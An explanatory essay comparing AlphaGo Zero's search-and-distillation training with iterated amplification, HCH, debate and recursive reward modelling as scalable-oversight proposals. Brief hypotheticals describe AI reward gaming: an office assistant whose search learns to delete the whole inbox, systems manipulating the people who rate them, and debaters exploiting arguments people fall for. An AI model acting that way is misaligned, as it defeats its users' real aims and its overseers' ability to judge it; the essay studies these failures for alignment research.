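# AlphaGo Zero as an analogue of iterated amplification and distillation

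## How AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification train a model

AlphaGo Zero is a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. It started from random play, without studying human games, and improved by running a search with its own neural network and then training the network to reproduce the search's results. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot judge unaided. It trains a model in a similar way. A person works out an answer with the help of many calls to the model, and the model then learns to give that answer directly.

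Christiano pointed out the resemblance the same month and argued that AlphaGo Zero is a proof of concept for his proposal. Critics replied that anyone can determine who won a game of Go from the rules, but hard questions have no comparable way to check an answer. This disagreement is part of the study of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge by themselves. The underlying problem is alignment, the degree to which a system is trying to do what its overseer wants, regardless of how capable it is.

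Both procedures alternate between amplification and distillation. In amplification, a search procedure or a person coordinates many calls to a model to get better answers than one call gives. Distillation trains a model to give the slower amplified system's answers directly. The next round of amplification then uses the improved model.

### The network in AlphaGo Zero

Two players of Go take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer can follow every line of play to its end, so a strong program has to pick out the moves worth examining and estimate how a position stands long before the game is over. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used a separate neural network for each of these jobs and learned first from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network,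 which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write as

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the position, given as the stones now on the board, the seven previous board states, and whose turn it is. The first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A rule or network that gives the probability of each move is called a policy, so p is the network's policy at s. The second output, v, is the value estimate, which predicts who will win. The paper's text describes v as the current player's probability of winning, but the network's last layer gives a number between −1 (a sure loss) and 1 (a sure win). On that scale, a v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of winning. θ stands for the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that training changes. They start random, so at first p and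 v carry no information about Go.

### One search, step by step

AlphaGo Zero plays far better when it looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) than when it just plays the move with the highest probability in p. MCTS explores promising moves more deeply than poor ones and recommends the moves it visited most.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) explains the older form of MCTS. Each simulation moves down the tree of positions that the search has already explored, then plays random moves until somebody wins, which is called a rollout. Over thousands of simulations, the wins and losses show which first moves are good. AlphaGo Zero replaces the rollout with the value estimate v when a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree.

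For every move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores a visit count N(s, a), a prior probability P(s, a) taken from the network's policy, and an average Q(s, a) of the values it has found beyond that move. During training it runs 1,600 simulations before each move it plays. A simulation starts at the current position and, at every position on the way down, takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

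U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c_puct is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more. The network's prior therefore guides the search early on, and Q gradually becomes more influential.

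The walk ends at a leaf, a position that the search has not yet expanded. The program runs the network once on the leaf to get p and v. It uses p as the priors for the moves out of the leaf, whose visit counts start at zero, and v as the evaluation of the leaf. For every move on the path to the leaf, the program then adds one to the visit count and includes v in the average that gives the move's Q, with v taken from the perspective of the player who made the move. If a simulation reaches a finished game, the program scores it by the rules.

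A small example shows how the two quantities trade off. Suppose only three moves, A, B and C, are worth considering, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let c_puct be 1. After 100 simulations, the moves have 50, 30 and 20 visits, and their averages Q are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.27. Their bonuses are 0.098, 0.097 and 0.095, which are almost equal because the visits have so far followed the priors. The differences in Q therefore determine the next move to explore. The sums are about 0.31, 0.40 and 0.37, so the next simulation follows B. Each visit to B lowers B's bonus, while the growing total raises the bonuses of A and C, so the search still visits them occasionally. If the averages stay the same, the visit counts after 1,600 simulations are near 200, 1,200 and 200, and all three sums are about 0.31. About three quarters of the simulations have then gone to B, although the network gave A the highest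 prior.

The program converts the visit counts N into search probabilities π, each proportional to N raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities match the shares of visits, here 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. AlphaGo Zero uses this setting for the first 30 moves of each training game so that its games differ. After that it brings τ close to zero, so that in effect it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that a move the network rates near zero may still be tried.

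Silver and colleagues report that π usually picks much stronger moves than p, so they describe MCTS as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. MCTS is the amplification step of AlphaGo Zero. It calls one network up to 1,600 times, using a fixed algorithm to select which positions to evaluate.

DeepMind's paper and the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto both describe AlphaGo Zero's search as having no rollouts. In *fig's shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, fig contrasts them with Christiano's own summary, which puts a rollout inside the amplification step. People who know the older programs can easily make this mistake. It doesn't change the general shape of the loop, but it matters to anyone asking where wins and losses enter the system, because in AlphaGo Zero most of that information enters later, when the network trains on finished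 games.

### Training the network on the search

The program produces training data by playing against itself, running a new search at every move. A game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns, or after 722 moves. The result, z, is then computed from the rules. For each position, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position yields a training example (s, π, z).

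In some games, the program's own estimate decides the result before the rules can. To save computing time, the program resigns when the search value falls below a threshold. As a check, DeepMind played a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations were in games the program could have won.

Training changes θ in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss

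l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the value estimate v was from the game result z, and minimizing it moves v towards z. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities π and the network's policy p, which is the sum over all moves of each move's probability in π times the logarithm of its probability in p, with the sign reversed. This term is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it is the distillation step, which trains the network to produce immediately the move probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to reach. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, keeps the parameters small, a common way to reduce overfitting.

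In the example above, the policy term is 0.125 × 0.69 + 0.75 × 1.20 + 0.125 × 1.61, or about 1.19, using natural logarithms. It cannot reach zero when the search divides its visits among several moves. Its minimum here is 0.74, when p is 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The training step raises the probability of B and lowers the other two, A the most. Suppose the network gave the position a value of v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so that z = 1. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the step raises v. The original estimate may still be right, because over many similar positions the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is exactly 0.2 if the player to move wins 60 per cent of the games. Single game results are noisy, so the program relies on having millions of them.

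The next search from a similar position starts with a higher prior on B, so it uses fewer simulations to establish that B is good and more to explore what happens after it. Training would stop changing the network if the search returned the same probabilities that the network already gave and the value estimates matched the average results. Such a state is a fixed point, a policy or set of values that the improvement procedure leaves unchanged.

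Anthony and colleagues arrived at the same arrangement for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. They called it expert iteration, with the slow tree search as the expert and the fast network as its apprentice. Their experiments help explain why AlphaGo Zero's network imitates the whole distribution of visits rather than only the chosen move. They trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its visit proportions. The two predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent, but the network trained on visit proportions played about 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) Training on visit proportions penalises a network only slightly for confusing two nearly equal moves, but heavily for confusing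 a good move with a blunder. The proportions also grade the moves that the search rejected, which helps later searches that have to weigh those moves again.

In the same experiments, Anthony and colleagues found that using their trained network to guide MCTS made the search stronger. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the plain version, although consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent.

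As a further safeguard, after every 1,000 training steps the newest network played 400 evaluation games against the best one so far, with both using search. DeepMind used the newest network to generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. The rules of Go therefore affect AlphaGo Zero's training in several places: they score any finished games inside the search, they determine z, and they determine who wins the evaluation games, and so which network generates the next batch of data.

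### The two training runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move, and the network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours the two programs played a match under the same time controls as the 2016 match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

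The second run used a network with twice as many processing blocks and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. At the end, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same search and learning algorithm but had begun from human games and used some handcrafted features of the board. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each turn of the loop as a small gain in strength in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, so these results come from a very long series of small improvements.

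DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players, and comparing the two helps show the effect of using the search as a teacher. The second network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, with 54.3 per cent correct against 49.0 per cent, and it was the stronger player at first. The self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Some of that advantage may come from the supply of games, since self-play produces new ones without end and human records are limited. But AlphaGo Zero's network also had a teacher that improved as it did, which a network that imitates people lacks.

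### Amplification with a person in charge

A computer can check who won a game of Go, but most useful work can't be checked this way. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. An algorithm can supply the signal for games, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Other tasks, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy, are too hard for one person to do well or to judge reliably when someone else does them. Waiting to see how a transit system performs would give one data point after ten years. Developers often use something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system optimized hard enough for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the people giving the ratings.

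Iterated amplification tries to build the missing training signal from easier questions. A person H and several copies of the model X work together on one problem, forming a composite system called Amplify^H(X). H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help answer it, and a copy of X answers the subquestion. H then asks another, perhaps prompted by the first answer, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes an answer A to Q. Splitting a question into helpful subquestions in this way is called decomposition. In the distillation step, X learns to predict A from Q alone by ordinary supervised learning.

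Suppose the question is whether a family of four should drive or take the train to a wedding 300 kilometres away. H might ask three things:

- What would each way of travelling cost?
- How long would each take from door to door?
- How likely is each to make the family late?

The copies of X reply that the car would cost €90 and take four hours, that the train would cost €160 and take three, and that roadworks make a long delay on the motorway fairly likely. H decides that missing the ceremony would be worse than spending an extra €70 and answers "take the train". X then trains on the original question and H's answer, without the subquestions. If the training goes well, X will later answer questions like this in a single step, and H can ask them as subquestions when planning the whole weekend.

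The facts in this example came from X, while the judgement that punctuality is worth €70 came from H. This division is central to the proposal. Christiano and colleagues say the person has to be involved because there is no external objective, meaning a measure of success independent of the judgement of the system in training and of its overseer. The standards for a good answer are contained only in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and X is supposed to learn those standards along with the skill.

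Training begins with X answering at random. Its subanswers are useless at this stage, so H can answer only questions simple enough to handle alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X gives sensible answers to simple questions, H can combine a few of them to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those in turn. The amplified system always performs a little better than X, which is trained to match it. Christiano and colleagues argue that this lead can be small, since X already has something to learn if ten copies directed by H do 10 per cent better than one copy alone. They also point out that the copies have advantages over a human team, because they can work one after another and without office politics.

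A person could not sit through the number of questions that training requires. The 2018 design therefore includes a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part of the work, and four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion, every subanswer and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H asks and concludes.
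3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ has to keep learning throughout, because X's replies change as X improves and H reacts to them differently. Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need much less data than X would need to learn the tasks from human answers, since asking a good subquestion is easier than solving the whole problem. Their experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both H′ and X.

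### The tree of people behind the model

Each round of training involves only one level of splitting, and repeated rounds add depth. Suppose that X imitates perfectly and that H always asks three subquestions. After the first round, X answers as H would alone. After the second, it answers as H would with three assistants who are each as good as H, making a group of four people. The third round gives each assistant three more assistants, for a total of 13 people. After the tenth, X reproduces the work of 29,524 people in a tree ten levels deep. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the trained agent approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

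Letting the tree grow without limit gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", Christiano's name for a person who answers questions by consulting other people, who can consult others in the same way. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it through an operator Amp, where Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) over and over aims at a model that amplification no longer changes. HCH is this fixed point:

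HCH = Amp(HCH)

Hubinger adds that training would reach this limit only with a perfect predictor, which would require unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time, so any real system would fall short. He also limits the claim to the version in which the model imitates the amplified answers. Christiano and colleagues also allow a version in which X is trained to maximise a reward supplied by Amplify^H(X), and the limit of that version may be different.

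*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, gives an example from arithmetic. The task is to multiply 351 by 5,019, and each worker has 15 minutes. The worker at the top can ask others for pieces of the calculation, such as 300 × 5,019, and add up the results. Each helper can ask for help in the same way. If the total number of requests for help is limited, the procedure is finite and could be tried with real people. HCH is the same procedure without that limit.

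The multiplication works because the pieces are easier than the whole and eventually become easy enough to answer directly. The definition of HCH does not guarantee this. If every person in the tree passed the question on unchanged, nobody would do any work, and the equation above would hold for any answer. HCH is a definite target only if the people in the tree break questions down until they can answer the parts. The quality of its answers would depend on who those people are and on whether hard questions can be broken down this way.

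The tree describes the training target and need not exist inside the trained model. Christiano and colleagues expect X to find its own way of answering questions, often handling a problem as a whole where H had split it into parts. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs its move probabilities in one pass, without building a tree.

### The two loops side by side

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
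|---|---|---|
| Model in training | A network f that gives move probabilities p and a value estimate v | A model X that answers questions |
| Starting point | Random parameters and random play | Random answers, with H answering the easiest questions alone |
| Amplification | MCTS, with 1,600 simulations a move | H asks copies of X subquestions and combines their answers |
| What directs the calls to the model | A fixed search algorithm | A person, or a model H′ that imitates the person |
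| Distillation | p moves towards the search probabilities π | X learns to predict the amplified answer A from Q |
| Second training target | v moves towards the game result z | None |
| Standard of success | A win or loss under the rules of Go | Implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers |
| Fixed point | A policy and values that search and self-play leave unchanged | HCH |

Christiano and colleagues call their method "very similar" to expert iteration and to AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi. They say the key difference is that the search in expert iteration works towards an objective set from outside, while the task in iterated amplification is defined only by how H breaks up a question and combines the answers.

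## The case for the analogy, and its place in early oversight proposals

Christiano argued from the similarity between AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a short post he published on 19 October 2017, the same day the paper by Silver and colleagues appeared in *Nature*. He called AlphaGo Zero a "nice proof-of-concept" for a promising way of building aligned AI. A year later, he and his co-authors named the external objective as the key difference between the two methods.

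### The argument of October 2017

A reinforcement learning system learns to behave in ways that score highly under a reward function. Christiano worries that nobody knows how to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. Developers of a Go program can directly reward the wins they want, but developers of an AI policy adviser have to reward some stand-in for good advice. The gap between the stand-in and the real aim matters more as the system gets better at earning the reward.

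Christiano then describes AlphaGo Zero in terms that leave reward out. The program has a policy improvement operator, namely tree search, and training moves the network towards a fixed point of that operator. If I stands for the improvement operator and D for distillation, each round replaces the current policy A with

A′ = D(I(A))

The operator I in this formula does not have to be a search for wins. Suppose another operator made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned, and distillation copied the result closely enough to preserve that alignment. If the first policy were aligned, every later one would be too, and after enough rounds the policy might be far more capable than any person, without anyone having had to write down what people value.

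Designing an improvement operator instead of a reward function would replace a very large problem with a smaller one. A reward function has to be right for every situation that a highly capable system might bring about, including ones no one has imagined, while an improvement operator has to get only one step right, from a policy that people more or less understand to a slightly better one. In 2017, Christiano thought this smaller problem was tractable, and that researchers could study it with either existing machine learning or groups of people working together. They could also test a candidate operator directly in AlphaGo Zero's architecture. If powerful AI systems turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, such an operator might get developers much of the way to an aligned system.

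But an argument that works one step at a time needs each step to be very reliable, or some way of correcting errors. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had about 200 rounds of self-play, each with 25,000 games. If each round had a 0.5 per cent chance of introducing a flaw, and later rounds never repaired flaws, the chance of finishing without one would be about 37 per cent. With a 0.05 per cent chance per round, it would be about 90 per cent. These figures are only illustrative.

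### Tree search and "think longer"

Christiano did not suggest using MCTS itself as the operator. He says that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. When a reader asked how he knew, another reader replied that MCTS maximizes whatever function it is given, and that optimizing an imperfect function strongly enough produces outcomes that differ from what people wanted.

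Suppose an AI office assistant has learned from human secretaries and nearly always replies to messages. Its developer adds a tree search to minimize the number of unanswered messages. The network gives a low prior to deleting the whole inbox, because secretaries don't do that. Sooner or later the search tries it, finds that it scores better than any reply, and runs most of its remaining simulations on that action. Distillation then trains the network to delete messages. The policy has improved by the search's measure, but the original network was much closer to what its user wanted.

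Christiano's other candidate is to let the policy "think longer". The system calls the same policy many times, and each call reads and updates a shared set of notes. An assistant asked to decline an invitation might draft a refusal on the first call, notice on the second that the sender is an old client, and soften the wording on the third. No call searches for the highest score. If every call comes from a policy that is trying to help, the extra time could let it catch its own mistakes about what the user wants. Christiano thinks longer thought might make a policy both smarter and more aligned, provided it starts out close enough to being aligned that it "wants" to be, in some sense.

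Christiano offers no experiment to support this, and it could fail. A slight bias in one call goes into the notes, and the next call builds on it. A long enough chain of reasonable steps can also end somewhere that the person who asked the question would reject. Christiano is suitably cautious in saying only that "think longer" might preserve alignment, though he states flatly that tree search with a simple goal would not.

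### What Go can and cannot test

"Proof of concept" covers three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Stability:** a network can learn from targets that it helped to produce without the training going astray.
- **Superhuman performance:** the loop can go past the level of the people who set it up.
- **Preservation of aims:** the system at the end is still trying to do what the system at the start was trying to do.

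Go provides evidence that this kind of training can be stable. A network that trains on its own output might amplify its errors, or cycle between strategies, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or the forgetting of earlier skills that previous research had led them to expect. That result depends on how they built the training loop. They sampled training positions from the latest 500,000 games, which keeps the network from fitting only its most recent play, and they let a new network generate games only after it had won a match against the old one. A question-answering system could not simply use the same check, because someone would have to decide which system's answers were better.

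The Go evidence is even more convincing on superhuman performance. In DeepMind's final tournament, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues point out that expert data may limit the performance of a system that learns from it. AlphaGo Zero's network avoided this limit because it learned from an amplified version of itself. However, the 5,185 rating is for the network combined with search, not the network alone.

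How much of this carries over to iterated amplification is less clear. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. They also list what AlphaGo Zero knows about Go before training, since anyone applying the method to another game would have to replace that knowledge. It includes the exact rules, which let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves. The program's main achievement was learning without human guidance, whereas iterated amplification uses a person's judgement in every round. AlphaGo Zero shows that a learner amplified by a search algorithm can serve as a teacher that isn't limited by human ability, but it gives no direct evidence about amplification that works through a person.

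AlphaGo Zero provides almost no evidence about whether a loop preserves aims, because it began with random parameters and so had no aims to preserve. It ended up trying to win because the rules of Go supplied that goal throughout training. One commenter on the post said that the eventual win keeps p tied to reality, and Christiano partly agreed.

After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favored a weak sequence of moves in the corner. After 47 hours it most often played one that is common among human professionals, and later it switched to a variation of its own. In Go, such changes count as progress as long as the program wins more. If a system that is supposed to share its overseer's values changed its preferences that much, someone would need a way to tell whether it had come to understand those values better or had lost them.

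A critic of Christiano's earlier work raised a more basic doubt about whether it is meaningful to say that a system stays aligned as it grows more capable. A reward function might match human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones people can think of. A weak agent would look aligned because it never leaves those circumstances. A much stronger agent can create circumstances the function was not meant to cover, and there may be no fact about whether the original alignment extends to them.

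The objection is strongest if alignment means holding a fixed list of values. Christiano's usual definition requires only that the system be trying to do what its overseer wants, and a system can keep trying as its abilities grow, just as a new employee and an experienced one can both be trying to help. The operator then has less to preserve, but it is also harder to check that the operator has preserved it, because an observer can't infer a system's intentions from its answers.

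### Whether the post describes AlphaGo Zero correctly

fig, the LessWrong contributor who noticed that Christiano's summary puts a rollout inside the amplification step, also objects to his use of the term supervised learning, which means training a model on examples with the right answers attached. Christiano writes that supervised learning trains both p and v, and that "once we have these two functions" the program chooses its moves by search. To fig this reads as two stages, with the learning first and the search added afterwards.

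AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, trained its policy network on human games and then through self-play. It used search only when the finished program played. AlphaGo Zero searches during training, and the comparison with iterated amplification and distillation rests entirely on this. DeepMind says that AlphaGo Zero learned solely by reinforcement learning.

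The *Nature* paper supports both sides to some extent. When Silver and colleagues trained their second network to imitate human players, they used the same loss function as for AlphaGo Zero. They put a probability of 1 on the human's move, instead of using the search probabilities π, and gave the value term a hundredth of its usual weight. A single training step is therefore much the same calculation in both cases, and AlphaGo Zero is a reinforcement learner because its examples come from its own play. Silver and colleagues also trace the policy half of their method to classification-based reinforcement learning, in which a program tries each move in many simulated games, labels the best one as a positive example and the rest as negative, and trains a policy to tell them apart. So Christiano's term fits the training step but is misleading about the whole method. He clearly had the right program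 in mind, because he goes on to say that p chases a moving target as the search improves, which was not true of AlphaGo Fan.

Christiano's argument depends on p learning to copy the search's decisions, which the loss function trains it to do. The argument also depends on the search then using the trained p. Silver and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari video games that trained a network on the output of a tree search but never used the network to guide the search. That system had distillation without repeated improvement, so it would not have been a precedent for Christiano's proposal.

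fig is right that AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts, but Christiano's post can be read more charitably. He mentions the rollout only when he refines his account so that A is the pair (p, v). An amplifier for that pair has to supply better targets for both p and v. Search supplies π as the target for p, and playing the game to its end supplies z as the target for v. Silver and colleagues call the latter process a policy evaluation operator. fig considers a similar reading but rejects it, arguing that finished games belong to the training step and Christiano is describing amplification. That seems too strict, since the network also trains on the search probabilities.

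Neither complaint damages the general argument, which needs only an operator that improves a policy and a network that learns to copy the result. But the details do expose a weakness in the comparison. The target for p comes from the program's own search, while the target for v comes from the rules of Go, and only the first has a counterpart in iterated amplification. Saying that supervised learning trains both obscures this difference.

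### The scheme before and after AlphaGo Zero

Christiano had a scheme of this kind before he compared it to AlphaGo Zero. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) set out a general programme of finding an aligned counterpart for whatever kinds of AI system actually work. If researchers succeed, everyone can use the aligned version. If they fail, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. The world then faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close researchers came.

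The slides present a scheme called ALBA as the counterpart to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error without planning ahead. The main challenge was producing the reward function, which ALBA would do by bootstrapping. A person would supply the rewards for a first agent, that agent would help supply the rewards for a more capable one, and so on.

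Because the programme went technique by technique, each new success in AI needed a new counterpart. AlphaGo Zero already had a bootstrapping loop, so its counterpart would keep most of the design and replace one component. Christiano had asked for a reward function in January, but the comparison led him to ask in October for an operator that improves a policy.

Developers will not use an aligned counterpart unless it performs about as well as the original. Readers of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* later argued about this requirement. One quoted Christiano's estimate, from another 2017 post, that the chance his basic strategy could eventually train benign agents that match the best model-free reinforcement learning was "perhaps as high as 50%".

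The reader who quoted this estimate was much more pessimistic. The reader imagined OpenAI building a system with general human-level abilities as fast as it could, and estimated how much longer an aligned version would take if distillation used only supervised learning that people had made safe. The reader gave a 5 per cent chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30 per cent for at most ten times and 60 per cent for at most a hundred times, because the best learning method that people can trust will probably perform worse than the best method of any kind. These are one person's guesses, but the underlying point is sound, and AlphaGo Zero is not evidence against it because DeepMind had no need to restrict its training to methods that would preserve a set of values.

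Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the proposal, which she called iterated distillation and amplification, explains it mainly by comparison with AlphaGo Zero. She starts from a trade-off between two ways of training a system. Training it on a broad goal lets it discover strategies no person would think of, but the goal will be slightly wrong, and pursuing it well could be disastrous. Training it to imitate people is safer but limits it to what people can do. AlphaGo Zero suggests a way to avoid this trade-off, because its network learns by imitation but still improves as what it imitates gets better.

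Cotra was careful to say where the analogy stops. Tree search is a fixed algorithm, and it is clear why it improves on the network's first guess: it looks further ahead. In Christiano's proposal, a person carries out the amplification by deciding what to delegate. In Cotra's example, the first version of a personal assistant learns to do the job roughly as its human trainer would. The trainer then assigns one copy to find a time for a team meeting, another to order a client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and the next version learns from the combined result. Her example therefore starts near human ability, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play.

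She also lists the conditions for the scheme to work. Distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to keep extending their abilities by delegating. Christiano's post covered these conditions in a single phrase about improving a policy while preserving its alignment. Listing them separately makes it easier to see that success at Go supports none of them directly.

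### Self-play with a human judge

In May 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a different use of game-playing methods in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model argue for competing answers to a question, and a person decides which made the better case. Each copy learns to win, which gives it a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that this lets a person judge the argument even if they could not answer the question alone.

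Debate borrows quite directly from Go. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes it as closely related to Christiano's proposal, but using self-play reinforcement learning to bootstrap. Self-play gives a learner an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so a Go program always has something to learn from a game. In a debate, a model clever enough to construct a misleading argument faces an opponent that is probably clever enough to refute it.

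Debate also restores the win-or-loss result that iterated amplification had given up. The models train on the result of each debate much as AlphaGo Zero's value estimate trains on z, the outcome of the game. But a debate's result is a person's verdict, so it isn't an external objective like the result in Go, which is determined by the rules. If people tend to fall for a certain kind of bad argument, the models will learn to use it through self-play.

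To Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference between iterated amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In iterated amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one and has no stake in the larger question. In debate, the answers come from a model defending a position, which gives it an incentive to mislead. Debate is meant to control this by giving the opposing model an incentive to object. Christiano later said that debate does not obviously fit the pattern of amplification followed by distillation. He and Irving nevertheless believed that the two proposals were nearly equivalent, in that probably either both would work or neither would.

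### Expert iteration without the external objective

Christiano's 2017 post cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that his approach could work. The paper and blog post that he and his colleagues published in October 2018 took the success of such game-playing programs as given, and used the comparison to explain what was new about their method. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) contrasts expert iteration, which reinforces an existing training signal, with iterated amplification, which builds one "from scratch".

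"From scratch" is a little strong, because the training signal comes from human judgement on small pieces of the task, although at the start there is no signal for the task as a whole. OpenAI assumes that a person can do very small pieces of a task and recognise how a larger piece breaks into smaller ones. In its example of defending a computer network, a person could split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and could judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

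Christiano and colleagues also place both methods in an older family called dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones and combining them. For a game small enough to write out in full, a program can fill in a table of values backwards, starting with finished games, then positions one move from the end, then two. Expert iteration does something similar with a neural network in place of the table. In iterated amplification, the questions that a person can answer alone correspond to the finished games. But the score of a finished game is correct by definition, whereas the quality of a person's answer to an easy question depends on that person's judgement.

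Christiano and colleagues say that with an external measure of quality, nobody would need to propose how to split up a question, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. By this reasoning, developers should use something like the game result where it exists. The 2018 paper used five small algorithmic tasks to test whether the loop could still learn without such a measure.

Evans and colleagues describe the proposal as using an approach similar to AlphaZero's, with a learned model of human reasoning steps in place of the game simulator. A Go program's simulator works out what the board looks like after a move. It is never wrong, so even a deep search considers only positions that could occur in a game. A learned model of how a person would break up a question can be wrong at any step, so a search that relies on it may consider steps that no sensible person would take.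 Readers who focus only on the missing game result could easily overlook this problem.

Evans and colleagues arrange tasks in levels T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each harder for people than the one before. The model learns two things from human data: the answers to the tasks in T₀, and how to turn a task at any higher level into finitely many tasks one level down. It then moves up the levels by training on its own solutions. Everything above T₀ depends on people being able to split every task in this way, which Evans and colleagues call a strong assumption.

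Evans and colleagues also used the comparison to explain the limits of distillation. They note that a full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and that one call to a model generally can't replace the whole tree. For example, a small neural network can't learn to multiply large integers in a single step, even from correct examples. AlphaZero faces the same difficulty with the tree of possible games. Its network plays chess and Go impressively but not perfectly, and the program is much stronger when it also searches during a match. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep amplification available after training and spend extra computation on hard questions, as AlphaZero does when it competes. This advice follows from the structure the two methods share, and it applies whether or not the training loop preserves human aims.

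The document proposed three projects for other researchers to take up. They covered high-school mathematics, training networks to imitate the internal steps of computer programs, and deciding how much computation each question needs. Evans and colleagues were not working on them as of June 2019.

### One framework for many proposals

Researchers at DeepMind published a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, in November 2018. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model. This works only while the user can tell good behaviour from bad. The recursive version uses the same method to train assistants that help the user judge the agent's behaviour.

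Suppose a city engineer has to assess an AI system's bridge design and can't review all of it. One assistant could check the load calculations and another could look for weaknesses in the soil survey. Each job is easier to judge than the whole design, so the engineer can train the assistants first and then use their reports when scoring the designer. The approach relies on evaluation being easier than doing the task.

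The DeepMind researchers said that recursive reward modelling could count as an instance of iterated amplification, though one of them recalled that they had thought of amplification as quite different while developing the idea. Asked how it fitted his agenda, Christiano defined iterated amplification very generally, as any algorithm in which one procedure makes an agent more capable, another uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent, and the output of each feeds the other. Recursive reward modelling fits this definition, and he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. He added that such a loop is probably the most natural way to train with current techniques, and that developers would quite likely use it even if nobody read his work. As evidence, he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration had appeared at around the same time.

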